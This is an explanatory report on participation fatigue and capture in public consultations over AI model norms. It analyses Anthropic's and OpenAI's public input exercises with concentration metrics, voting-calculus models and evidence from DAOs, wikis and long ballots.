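# Participation fatigue and capture in public input into AI values

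## What is public input into AI values, and what counts as fatigue or capture?

Public input into AI values means asking people outside an AI company how its models should behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have both tried it. Each publishes the principles it trains its models to follow, in a document that OpenAI calls the Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. Both documents are examples of *model norms*. A *public input process* is any organised way of asking outsiders about such norms, whether by survey, online discussion, vote or assembly.

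Older schemes that invited everyone to take part have often ended with few people taking part and even fewer making the decisions, but low participation does not by itself establish fatigue or capture. *Participation fatigue* is a fall in people's willingness to take part, or in the care they take when they do, caused by being asked too often or for too much. *Capture* is a lasting condition in which a small group steers a process meant to serve a wider public.

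### From written norms to model behaviour

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. The developer then trains it further on examples and judgements of good answers, and written norms mostly shape the model at this later stage. In Constitutional AI, a technique Anthropic has used since 2023, the model itself judges answers against a written set of principles, and its judgements are used as feedback in training. When Anthropic announced a new constitution in January 2026, it said Claude models now also use the text to write practice conversations, produce answers in line with the constitution's values and rank possible answers. All of this material can be used to train later models.

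OpenAI, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), describes a looser link between its Spec and how it trains its models. The Spec sets out the behaviour the company wants but leaves the training method open. Staff use different techniques for different kinds of behaviour, then test models on scenarios meant to cover as much of the Spec as possible. The models still fall short of the Spec. OpenAI says this is because training lags behind revisions, can accidentally teach the wrong thing, and cannot cover every situation, and because a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that do not carry over to new cases.

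For a member of the public to change how a model behaves, staff have to turn their request into text, and training has to turn that text into behaviour. A consultation can change the wording of a rule but have little effect on what users see.

### Where the public can come in

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, see opportunities for collective decisions at almost every stage of development, including whether to build a system, how to collect and label data, and which training objectives to choose. They argue that meaningful control requires attention to all of these stages. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, are more selective. They consider low-level design choices poorly suited to community control and questions about values much better suited. There are four main openings for public input into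 model norms.

People can propose and vote on the principles for a model. In 2023 Anthropic had about 1,000 people do this, and researchers reduced the suggestions to 75, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). This form of input gives participants the most freedom because they write the options themselves, although someone still has to merge and cut their suggestions.

Ranking answers demands less of participants. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people ranked four possible answers to each of a series of prompts, without having to read the Spec. But this leaves the organiser with the difficult task of inferring a general rule from many particular choices. OpenAI conceded that this step is not an exact science, and it did not check the final proposals with the participants.

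A third opening is review of a draft, or of a published version that can still be revised. Reviewers see the wording, so they can later check whether it changed, but a long and technical document is likely to attract people used to reading such documents. Anthropic sought comments on its constitution from outside experts. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when OpenAI reorganised its Spec around five values in October 2026, it asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck.

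Finally, people can contest results once a model is in use. Users can report what the model did, even if they missed every earlier consultation, and enough similar reports make a case for changing it. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that democratic legitimacy requires both a say in the rules beforehand and a way to revoke consent to ongoing action.

### Where the evidence comes from

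AI developers have not consulted the public for long enough to show how the process changes when it is repeated for years, so most of the evidence comes from three older institutions.

A *decentralised autonomous organisation*, or DAO, is a body run through software on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep in agreement. Its members hold tokens, which they can usually buy and sell, and most commonly a member's voting power is proportional to the number of tokens they hold. Allen and colleagues note that DAOs have run systems worth billions of dollars for over a decade, and that their votes are generally public. Researchers therefore have an unusually complete record of who voted and with what weight. However, tokens are also investments, unlike views about how a chatbot should behave.

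Participatory budgeting lets residents propose and vote on projects for part of a public budget. Porto Alegre in Brazil began the practice in 1989, and cities in many countries have since adopted it. A city typically repeats the exercise every year or two, so it is possible to see how turnout changes over time.

A citizens' assembly is a group of perhaps a hundred people chosen by lottery (*sortition*), usually with quotas so that the group resembles the population. Members hear evidence, discuss it over several days and vote on recommendations. The government or parliament that convened them can usually accept or ignore these recommendations.

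For fatigue and capture, the most important difference between these institutions is whether they recruit a panel that meets once or run a standing process open to all. The organiser of a panel decides whom to invite, what to ask and when to stop. Nobody has time to build up influence, and an outside group cannot easily fill the panel with its supporters. But people who decline an invitation may differ from those who accept, and entry rules exclude others (OpenAI's participants had to read English). Once the panel dissolves, its members have no standing to object to what the organiser does with their work.

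In a standing open process, anyone can come back and object, but those who do are likely to be the people with the most time or the most at stake. Each new round tests their patience again. An organised group can also send its supporters. Fatigue occurs mainly in processes like this, although a long enough survey can tire a panel in an afternoon.

### Measuring who decides

*Turnout* is the share of people entitled to take part who do so. A town vote has a register of eligible voters, but a developer that invites "the public" has none, so its turnout may only make sense as a share of the people it contacted.

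The *effective number of deciders* measures how evenly influence is spread among those who take part. To calculate it, each person's share of the total influence is squared, the squares are added up, and one is divided by the sum. That sum is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure market concentration. The index equals the chance that two votes drawn at random, with the first put back before the second draw, belong to the same person. If everyone has an equal share, the effective number is the number of participants.

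A third measure is the smallest number of participants who together hold a majority. Blockchain research calls it the Nakamoto coefficient, after Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (Ju, Valavi and colleagues, 2025) uses a threshold of 51 percent, while *Designing a Token Economy* (2026) uses anything above 50 percent, which is the more natural reading of "majority".

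Suppose five people hold 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10 percent of the votes. The squares of their shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.28, and one divided by 0.28 is about 3.6. The votes are therefore about as concentrated as if three or four people held equal shares. The largest holder doesn't have a majority, but the two largest together hold 70 percent and can decide any majority vote.

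Both numbers are useful because either can mislead on its own. If one person holds 51 percent and forty-nine others hold 1 percent each, the effective number is about 3.8, slightly better than in the group of five, yet one person wins every vote. The majority count, as Ju and colleagues point out, carries no information about anyone outside the winning set. If the two largest holders have 26 and 25 percent, the count is two whether the rest belongs to two other people or to forty-nine, but the effective number is about 4 in the first case and 7.4 in the second.

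Studies of DAOs also often report the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality towards 1 when one participant has almost everything. *Future of Algorithmic Organization* (2024) applies it to voting power in 100 DAOs, alongside the Nakamoto coefficient and another measure of spread. Ju and colleagues object that the Gini coefficient measures inequality but not the number of participants. One person with all the power scores 0, as do four people with equal shares.

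All these figures depend on what the analyst counts. Different people may own the tokens, cast the votes, have the right to make proposals and have the power to carry them out. Where each person has one vote, the effective number based on votes always equals the headcount, and it does not show who wrote the options.

### Four problems that look alike

Low turnout, falling turnout, unrepresentative turnout and concentrated influence can each occur without the others, though complaints about participation tend not to distinguish them. The table uses an imaginary town of 10,000 adults, half renters and half owners, that holds a vote every year. In each row, the town has only one of these problems.

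| Problem | Turnout of adults, year 1 | Turnout of adults, year 3 | Renters among voters, year 3 | Effective number of deciders, year 3 | Smallest majority, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low turnout | 3% | 3% | 50% | 300 | 151 |
| Falling turnout | 80% | 60% | 50% | 6,000 | 3,001 |
| Unrepresentative turnout | 70% | 70% | 36% | 7,000 | 3,501 |
| Concentrated influence | 70% | 70% | 50% | about 6 | 3 |

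Although only 300 people vote in the top row, their decision will usually be close to the one the whole town would have made if they resemble the town in their opinions as well as their housing. The third row is more worrying despite its high turnout. Ninety percent of owners vote but only 50 percent of renters do, so owners outnumber renters by almost two to one at the polls. This is *self-selection*, the skew that arises when people who choose to take part differ from people who do not. In the last row, the town weights votes by tokens. Five voters hold 18 percent of the tokens each, and the other 6,995 share the remaining 10 percent.

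The last row is plausible. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) covers five large DAO systems in which many token holders had delegated their votes, meaning they had handed them to someone else. The number of people delegating made involvement look broad, but voting power was highly concentrated, with a Gini coefficient above 0.94 in all five systems.

Fatigue can reduce turnout, but falling turnout alone doesn't establish fatigue, because people also leave when they are content, have moved away or no longer expect results. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports that 685 of about 1,000 original participants returned when OpenAI researchers ran a follow-up to the ranking exercise. That count doesn't show whether the others were tired of taking part or just busy. Fatigue can also occur while turnout holds steady, if people keep answering but think less about their answers. Hitzig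 and colleagues had to discard entries such as "+1" and "I like this" where they had asked for criteria, though such answers may come from people who never cared much.

### Who does the capturing

Active participants can capture a process without breaking a rule or even meaning to, because as others stop turning up, fewer votes are needed to win. In the town with 3 percent turnout, 151 people can make a decision that binds 10,000. Allen and colleagues warn that low participation already allows minority control in DAOs, and that the technical difficulty of AI development could put off non-experts and leave effective power with a technical minority. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which is about AI in cities, similarly warns that without institutional support, participation can narrow to people with time and expertise.

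Outside interests, such as companies, campaign groups or governments, may work through participants by buying votes, mobilising supporters or mounting a *Sybil attack*, in which one person poses as many. The usual measures can then appear to improve as the problem gets worse. If one person adds 500 fake accounts to the town's 300 real voters, the effective number appears to rise to 800, but it is about 2.6 once the fake accounts' votes are attributed to the person who controls them.

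The organiser can capture a process through *agenda control*, the power to choose the questions, the options and the information participants see, and by choosing which answers to use. *The urban right to AI* warns that organisations can take up community input selectively while keeping control of the agenda. Measures of turnout and concentration do not detect this because they count participants, not the organiser. In OpenAI's ranking exercise, staff selected the prompts beforehand, and an internal review adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside. OpenAI disclosed all of this, and keeping the final decision is not in itself capture. It would become capture if, round after round, the company adopted only proposals it already favoured and presented the outcome as the public's choice. Distinguishing the two requires comparing a record of what people asked for with what changed.

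### When a small group is not a fault

Few people think a twelve-member jury is too small, and a small active group giving input on AI values may simply be the part of the public that has studied the material. Model norms are complicated enough that some division of labour is probably unavoidable. OpenAI remarks that nobody can hold all the behaviours, the training process and the consequences in their head, and Bachmann and colleagues accept that advocacy groups, civil society organisations or regulators may stand in for the public on technical questions.

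It matters more whether the group is accountable and easy to replace. Others should be able to find out who its members are, what they decided and why. They should also be able to join the group, outvote it or take back a delegated vote at the next round without much difficulty. The test comes when the group backs something that most inactive people dislike. If those people turn up and defeat it, the group had been deciding with their permission. If they hear of it too late, or could never gather enough votes, the group was already in control. Silence before then is poor evidence either way, because people who are content and people who have given up are both counted as inactive.

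Who decides over time is as informative as how many people decide. If the same two people hold the majority for three years, the effective number of deciders is the same as if a different pair held it each round, but only the first case fits the definition of capture.

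## How have AI developers asked the public so far, and who took part?

Most consultations by AI developers have recruited a panel of about 1,000 people and asked them to judge short statements or sample answers. The developer then decided what to do with the results. Organisers have rarely consulted the same people again, so these consultations provide more evidence about who is included and who writes the options than about participant fatigue.

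### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked a sample of Americans to write principles for a chatbot, then used those principles to train a model. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues say they believe it was the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public.

A survey company, PureSpectrum, supplied 1,002 US adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region. Race was not among the criteria because the company's tools did not support it. The researchers asked candidates whether they had read news about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends, and removed those with no familiarity. They had run a pilot without this screen and got poor data, even after trying to teach participants about the subject.

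Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, since a March 2023 survey had found that 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But 42 percent had not. If the screen excluded roughly the same people, it removed about two-fifths of the adult population, and they were unlikely to be a random subset. The sample is better described as representative of Americans who already knew something about AI.

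Participants used a modified version of Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The researchers began with 21 seed statements to show the first participants what a suitable statement looked like. In pilots without seeds, people were often confused and proposed statements that were out of scope. Seven of the seeds came from Anthropic's existing constitution. The researchers wrote others to cover a range of views, including one on putting marginalised communities first and one on protecting free speech even when the content might be harmful.

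Huang and colleagues doubt that the seed statements changed the result, because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. This argument is reasonable for the votes but weaker for the statements participants wrote, since the seeds were there to teach them what kind of statement to submit.

Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. The researchers found that this rule reduced duplicates and nonsense. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. That is about 38 votes per participant, only slightly more than the rule required for adding a statement. Huang and colleagues give the average as 34, but that is the number of votes per submitted statement.

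Moderators cut the 1,127 statements to 275. They used criteria set in advance to remove duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements, and anything irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. Where they could, they rewrote statements instead of deleting them. For example, "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users." Deleting duplicates is fairly harmless, but deciding what was relevant required more judgement. The moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity", reasoning that the model had no way to report anything. That made sense for a chatbot in 2023, but AI agents can now send messages and operate other software, so a moderator today would need a different reason to remove it.

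### What group-aware consensus rewards and blocks

To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers ranked them by *group-aware consensus*, a measure designed for Polis. The software first compresses each person's voting record into a position on a two-dimensional map, using a standard technique called principal components analysis. A clustering algorithm then divides the map into groups of people who tend to vote alike. In this case it found two groups. The score of a statement *s* is the product of the groups' estimated probabilities of agreeing with it:

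GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group 1, *s*) × P(agree | group 2, *s*) × … × P(agree | group *k*, *s*)

The score runs from 0, when no one in at least one group agrees, to 1, when everyone in every group does. If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The lowest score that got a statement into the public constitution was 0.723, so this statement would have narrowly missed inclusion.

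Multiplying protects small groups because each group counts once, whatever its size. Suppose one group has 900 members and the other 100, and everyone votes on everything.

| Hypothetical statement | Agree in group of 900 | Agree in group of 100 | Agree overall | Score | Result at 0.723 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked equally by both | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | included |
| Very popular, with some dissent in the small group | 95% | 70% | 92.5% | 0.665 | left out |
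| Unanimous in the large group | 100% | 72% | 97.2% | 0.72 | left out |
| Backed mainly by the small group | 40% | 100% | 46% | 0.40 | left out |

In the third row, 28 people out of 1,000 block a statement that the other 972 support. They can do this without opposing it, because a "pass" also lowers the probability of agreement. The last row shows that a small group can block a statement but cannot get its own adopted without strong support from the large one.

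Whether this is a fault depends on what a constitution is for. A rule that governs how a chatbot treats everyone arguably should not offend a whole bloc of opinion, and the researchers adopted the measure to guard against the tyranny of the majority. However, the measure protects only groups that the algorithm detects. Disabled people, for instance, would have no veto unless their votes across many statements set them apart. An organised set of participants who voted in the same unusual pattern might be counted as a separate group and gain a veto. A statement's score also falls as the number of groups rises, even if support within each group stays the same. With 90 percent support in every group, a statement scores 0.81 with two groups, 0.73 with three and 0.66 with four, which is below the cut-off.

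The researchers based the cut-off on the number of ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution rather than on a required level of agreement. They counted 95 distinct ideas in that document and took the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. They reasoned that training was more likely to work if the two documents were similar in length and density.

With the votes available, it was also hard to tell which side of the cut-off some statements belonged on. If participants had spread their votes evenly over the 275 statements, each statement would have had about 139 votes, or roughly 70 from each of two equal groups. A statement with 85 percent support in both groups would score almost exactly at the cut-off, with a margin of error of about 0.1. The median score was 0.70, so many statements probably fell within that margin, and another sample of Americans might have moved some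 of them across the cut-off.

Staff then turned the chosen statements into training text. Two people separately split the statements into single ideas, and three people separately merged those that overlapped, settling differences by consensus. They reworded each resulting principle as an instruction for choosing between responses, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They gave every principle the same weight, although participants presumably cared about some more than others. They left the model to handle conflicts between principles.

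### Did the public's text change the model?

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one with the public's text and one with Anthropic's. About half of the concepts in the two texts overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It also described what the model should do more often than what it should avoid.

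The two models scored within half a percentage point of each other on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. It was also more likely to answer contentious questions that have a factual answer. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why it was not, while the other model refused to answer.

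These differences fit the differences between the two constitutions, but none of the tests measured how closely either model followed its own. Participants also voted without seeing examples of model behaviour, so they may not have foreseen how their principles would affect a model. When Anthropic released the Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said this research had led it to add a principle on respect for disability rights.

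### OpenAI's grants and early pilots

OpenAI started in 2023 by giving ten outside teams $100,000 each to design and test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. It picked them from nearly 1,000 applicants in 113 countries. Their projects included video discussions, chatbots that interviewed people about their values, and tools for public audits of models. One team, Inclusive.AI, compared voting methods.

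According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), many of the teams found that public opinion changed often, even from one day to the next. Some of that change may be noise, because the teams used very different methods and two samples of 500 people can differ by about six percentage points on an evenly divided question by chance alone. But if people's views on AI do change this quickly, a single survey soon goes out of date. OpenAI concluded that a process should reach values that are harder to shift and also be sensitive enough, or repeated often enough, to detect real changes. More frequent rounds would also require more from participants, which can tire them.

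The participants seem to have wanted the policy to be revised. In the sessions run by a team called Collective Dialogues, 85 percent on average supported a clause saying that the policy should be expanded and updated regularly, though supporting future updates is easier than helping to write them.

The teams also had trouble recruiting people who are not easy to reach online. Some found that online recruits were more optimistic about AI than others, and that optimists were more supportive of how models behaved. This casts some doubt on any panel recruited over the internet, even one balanced by age and gender, because organisers don't normally set quotas for attitude to AI. Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, held discussions in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, which speech recognition software struggled to transcribe. Another team, Ubuntu-AI, built a platform to pay African creative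 workers for contributing.

Every Collective Dialogues session included a few people who felt strongly that an AI assistant should never refuse certain questions, but majority voting overrode them. Under group-aware consensus, the same people might have blocked the restrictions if the software had placed them in a separate cluster. The counting rule can therefore determine whether a determined minority prevails, even when the participants are the same.

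OpenAI then set up a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its work. When it released the first Model Spec in 2024, it invited public comments for two weeks, The Decoder reported. By February 2025 it was also running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI credited these pilots with some changes to the text but conceded that they did not yet reflect broad perspectives (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025).

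### The 2025 collective alignment study

OpenAI's largest published exercise, the ranking study, followed in August 2025. Its roughly 1,000 participants came originally from more than 50 countries and lived in 19, with about a third in the United States. They could explain their choices in their native language. Each reviewed 5 to 20 of the preselected prompts. Each prompt had four answers. OpenAI generated three of them to represent different opinions about the ideal reply, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, one of its models.

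OpenAI wanted to compare people's rankings with the Model Spec, but the Spec does not rank answers. The company therefore had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

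The 80 percent figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that another model might have interpreted the same sentences differently. Some of the agreement may have appeared whatever the Spec said, because the ranker had already been trained on data about human preferences. OpenAI also chose prompts on which reasonable people might differ, so the figure does not estimate how often the public would approve of an ordinary ChatGPT answer.

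The company tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a researcher read the preferences and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported, contradicted or did not mention the idea behind each change. In the other, a model found patterns of disagreement, drafted changes, and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher picked up nuances that the automated method missed, including in a conversation with indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher could not read everything if there were many more participants.

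Both methods still infer a general rule from particular choices. A participant who prefers one answer about an election to three others has not endorsed a rule about political speech, and OpenAI never asked the participants about the final proposals. The company also worries that a process with many automated steps may lack legitimacy because people find those steps hard to interpret.

### What OpenAI adopted and what it refused

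OpenAI separated clarifications, where people wanted what it had already meant the Spec to say, from changes of principle. It also warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority in the Spec. OpenAI reserves the highest levels of authority for limits that users and developers cannot override, while most other rules are defaults that they can. Public input is therefore more likely to change the defaults, which a dissatisfied user can often switch off anyway, than the limits that bind everyone.

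One change that OpenAI adopted concerned political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces the wording before and after. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate them. The new text allows political content written for a broad or unspecified audience, on the same condition, and says this applies to any topic, politician or party. The revision makes the permission clearer but does not obviously extend it.

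OpenAI did not adopt two more permissive policies that many participants supported. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that many participants favoured allowing political content tailored to particular audiences, and a large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI refused the first because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. It deferred the second, saying it agreed in principle but needed more research and product work to do it responsibly.

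There is a good case for the first refusal. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and a tailored message that looks harmless on its own could be dangerous when a campaign sends out millions. OpenAI designed the study to reveal preferences about single answers, so it could not show what people would have thought after considering the wider effect. The company raised the strongest argument against the participants' preference at a stage when they could not reply. A fairer test would have put that argument to them and asked again.

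The company adopted the public's views where they made an existing rule clearer, but not where they conflicted with its own assessment of risk or readiness. One round cannot establish capture, but the pattern is worth watching in later rounds.

### What happened when OpenAI asked again

The same study produced CoVal, the dataset that OpenAI researchers released in January 2026. Besides ranking answers, participants scored six ready-made criteria for each prompt, from −10 for something the model should avoid to +10 for something it should do, and could add their own. After cleaning, 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria remained. Participants did not see the criteria others had written, so they rated only their own additions and the ready-made criteria. In Collective Constitutional AI, however, participants could see and support one another's ideas.

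Hitzig and colleagues published a full version with all the usable criteria and a core version with at most four compatible criteria per prompt. Only the full version preserves conflicts between criteria. On whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, some people wanted balanced arguments, while one criterion called for a clear, one-sided stance. Under the core version, a response should give thorough pros and cons. The researchers warn that the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants. This is hard to avoid when criteria are selected for the highest average ratings.

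With nearly 17 participants per prompt, the average person must have worked through about 16 prompts, reading some 64 answers, scoring almost 100 criteria and explaining the rankings. People could well have become less careful towards the end. Comparing the length or consistency of participants' early and late responses would be a simple test of fatigue within a single session.

The follow-up included 685 of the original participants and 297 newcomers from 31 countries. Each participant ranked new answers for up to 20 prompts. The researchers tested whether scores built from the original criteria could predict these rankings. Both returning and new participants preferred the higher-scoring answer in a pair a little over 60 percent of the time.

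That similarity is mildly reassuring, since the people who returned were not too unusual for their criteria to predict what newcomers preferred. The number who returned is harder to interpret. If 1,000 people were invited, 685 returning is a high rate for a demanding task, but if OpenAI stopped recruiting once it had enough people, the number mostly reflects the company's target.

### Meta's forums and the Global Dialogues

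Meta, which owns Facebook and develops the Llama models, has used longer discussions. Its community forums use deliberative polling, in which participants answer a survey, read briefing material, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. In 2022, Meta ran a forum on harassment in virtual reality with about 6,000 people from 32 countries. A 2023 forum on generative AI had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Another in 2024 had around 900 from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab worked with Meta on all three.

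Unlike members of the other panels, these participants had time to hear other people's reasons. Huang and colleagues list the lack of such discussion among the shortcomings of their own method. But deliberation can take several hours, and someone who gives up that much time may be more interested in the subject than someone who answers a short survey.

Since 2024, the Collective Intelligence Project has held frequent Global Dialogues, in which it asks around 1,000 people per round, from dozens of countries, what they hope for and fear from AI. Because the project is independent of any one developer, it can ask questions that a company might prefer to avoid, but no developer has to respond to the answers.

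### Public input in the current documents

Anthropic's 2026 constitution appears to draw less on public input than the experimental one of 2023. Anthropic credited outside experts and earlier Claude models with feedback when it announced the document, and it described no new public survey. Ideas from 2023 may have survived in it, as the disability principle did in the earlier text, but the 1,002 participants did not take part in approving the new document.

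OpenAI used a more mixed process to produce its October 2026 Model Spec. In March 2026 it said that any employee can propose a change and that a group from several departments approves the final text. Dozens of employees had written parts of it. Public feedback is one of four regular sources of revisions, alongside problems found internally, changes in company policy, and new products or capabilities. OpenAI says many changes since 2024 have come from the public through feedback forms, published criticism and organised consultations.

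Neither Constantin nor Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions a public study behind the October revision. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI will keep improving the Spec as it learns from research, real-world use and feedback. The new Spec keeps objectivity as one of its stronger defaults. The 2025 participants had largely supported this principle, but their support hardly explains its inclusion, because OpenAI had already written it into the February 2025 version and based their prompts on that version.

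Both companies still write their own model norms and treat the public as one adviser among several. Neither has promised to adopt a panel's recommendations or to hold another panel by a set date.

### Which of these could show fatigue?

Collective Constitutional AI cannot show whether participation declines over repeated rounds, because its participants took part only once. The Meta forums on AI cannot show this either, because they moved to different countries in 2024 and so had new participants. The ten grant projects were prototypes. OpenAI's follow-up for CoVal is the only exercise here with a published count of returning participants, but one return visit is not enough to show a trend.

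The Global Dialogues have run often enough to look for fatigue, but a steady 1,000 participants per round would not show that people remain willing to take part. An organiser who recruits from a large online panel can replace everyone who drops out. Fatigue would show in measures such as the share of invited people who start, the share of starters who finish, and the number of invitations needed to fill a round. The same caution applies to every panel of "about 1,000" in this field, because that number is usually the organiser's target and can stay the same while turnout falls.

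OpenAI's feedback process for the Model Spec comes closest to a permanent, open process. Anyone can comment at any time, as often as they like, so both fatigue and capture are possible. To detect them, an outsider would need to know how many people comment, how many of them have commented before, and whose comments lead to changes. Without this information, an outsider couldn't tell whether 10,000 comments came from 10,000 people or from 50.

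## Why do most people stay out, and why do participants stop?

Any ChatGPT user can send OpenAI a comment on the Model Spec, but probably only a tiny fraction ever will. Turnout is usually low in DAO votes too, and most people invited to a citizens' assembly decline. Political scientists built a simple model of why people stay out of elections, and it may explain low participation in company consultations better than it explains turnout in elections.

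### The calculus of voting

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that a rational person compares what they might gain by voting with the trouble of doing it. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook gave the argument its standard form in 1968. A person votes if

pB + D > C

where *B* is the benefit to them if their side wins, *p* is the probability that their own vote changes the result, *D* is the value they place on doing their duty, and *C* is the cost of voting, including the time it takes to learn about the choice.

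In a large election, *p*, the chance that one vote changes the outcome, is tiny. *Three Stories about the Chance of Casting a Pivotal Vote* (Usher, 2011) assumes that a coin flip settles ties, which makes *p* half the chance of a tie among the other voters. If there are *N* other voters, each equally likely to support either side, the chance of a tie is about √(2/(π*N*)). For a million voters that is 0.0008, so *p* is about 1 in 2,500. If each voter instead has a 51 percent chance of supporting one side, the expected margin is 20,000 votes and the chance of a tie falls to about 10⁻⁹⁰.

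Real voters never know the level of support that precisely. In another of Usher's examples, a voter expects one side to get between 48 and 52 percent of a million votes and considers every result in that range equally likely. There are about 40,000 possible results, so the chance of a tie is 1 in 40,000 and *p* is 1 in 80,000. If voting costs $20 in time and trouble, a purely self-interested person would vote only if victory were worth at least $1.6 million to them.

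Many people vote anyway. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) contrasts the low turnout that the theory predicts for large elections with the moderate turnout seen in practice. The theory predicts that some people will vote, because a single vote would decide the result if everyone else stayed at home. But self-interest alone cannot explain why tens of millions of people vote in a national election.

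The usual explanation is *D*, a sense of duty to vote. Kostelka (2025), in *Understanding Voter Fatigue*, notes that researchers have found it to be one of the main reasons people vote. Critics objected that adding *D* made the theory true by definition, because it could explain any vote by saying the voter felt enough duty. Ordeshook (2006) replied that nobody makes this complaint when hunger explains why someone enters a restaurant. The reply works only if researchers can measure duty separately from voting, as they can measure hunger separately from eating out. Surveys do measure duty, so the theory is testable, but it doesn't explain where the sense of duty comes from.

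Some voters may also care how the result affects other people. Suppose the better result is worth only $10 to each of a million citizens. If *p* is 1 in 80,000, one vote is worth an expected $125 to society. Someone who cares about strangers a fifth as much as about themselves would count that as $25, enough to cover the $20 cost. As the electorate grows, *p* falls but more people benefit, so this motive need not weaken.

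People probably feel much less duty to take part in a consultation on model norms. Few grow up believing that good citizens comment on a company's chatbot policy. Taking part can also require more effort, because the documents are long and technical. *p* depends on the developer as well as on other participants. If the developer follows the majority only half the time, *p* is half as large.

In a panel of 1,000 participants, with the same uncertainty between 48 and 52 percent, *p* is 1 in 80, a thousand times higher than with a million. Few participants are likely to do this calculation, and payment probably matters more to them. Both the higher *p* and the payment favour a paid panel over an open call for comments, but neither gives people outside the panel a reason to take an interest.

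### Who organises, and who ends up in charge

The calculus describes one person's decision. Mancur Olson, another economist, asked in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) which groups act together when members benefit whether or not they help. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake often succeeds, because one member may gain enough to make doing all the work worthwhile. In a large group where each member has little at stake, most leave the work to others unless contributors get something extra, such as a service reserved for members.

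Suppose a change to a rule about product recommendations would earn five retailers $1 million each and cost 50 million chatbot users 50 cents each. The users would lose $25 million in total, five times what the retailers would gain. It would still make sense for a retailer to pay a team to write comments, but not for a user to spend an hour writing one. Olson's argument therefore predicts that concentrated interests will be overrepresented in an open consultation. It explains mass campaigns for civil rights or clean air less well, because many people gave their time to those for little personal gain.

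Robert Michels, a sociologist who studied European socialist parties before the First World War, proposed an "iron law of oligarchy", which holds that a small group of leaders gains control of an organisation as it becomes large and complex. These leaders then develop an interest in preserving the organisation and their own place in it, which may conflict with what members want. If the law applies to a standing consultation, early regulars will gain influence and keep it.

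Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested the idea on 683 of the largest wikis hosted by Wikia, using records from 2004 to April 2010. Anyone could join these wikis, as anyone can join an open consultation. As wikis gained contributors, they became less likely to appoint new administrators. Administrators also did more administrative work and reversed more edits by experienced contributors, even after the researchers controlled for the overall level of each activity.

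These results fit Michels' prediction, but they don't prove his explanation. A mature wiki may need fewer new administrators, and some of the reversals may have been ordinary quality control. Shaw and Hill also found that some wikis stayed more democratic than others, so Michels' "iron law" is not absolute. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset and his co-authors, describes a well-known exception, the American printers' union, in which two organised parties competed for control for many years.

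### Does asking more often tire people?

Some of the best evidence on fatigue within a single vote comes from California's long ballots. *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour* (Augenblick and Nicholson, 2016) compares votes on the same contest when it appeared at different positions on different ballots because the number of local issues before it varied. Voters who faced more decisions before a contest were more likely to skip it, vote for the status quo or choose the first candidate listed. The paper estimates that without this effect, abstentions would have been 8 percent lower and 6 percent of the propositions in the data would have passed instead of failing.

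The tendency to choose the status quo matters for AI developers because the status quo in a consultation on model norms is normally the developer's existing text. A long questionnaire could therefore produce support for the company's position from people who were merely tired. Varying the order of the questions would spread this bias across topics and make it measurable, but would not remove it.

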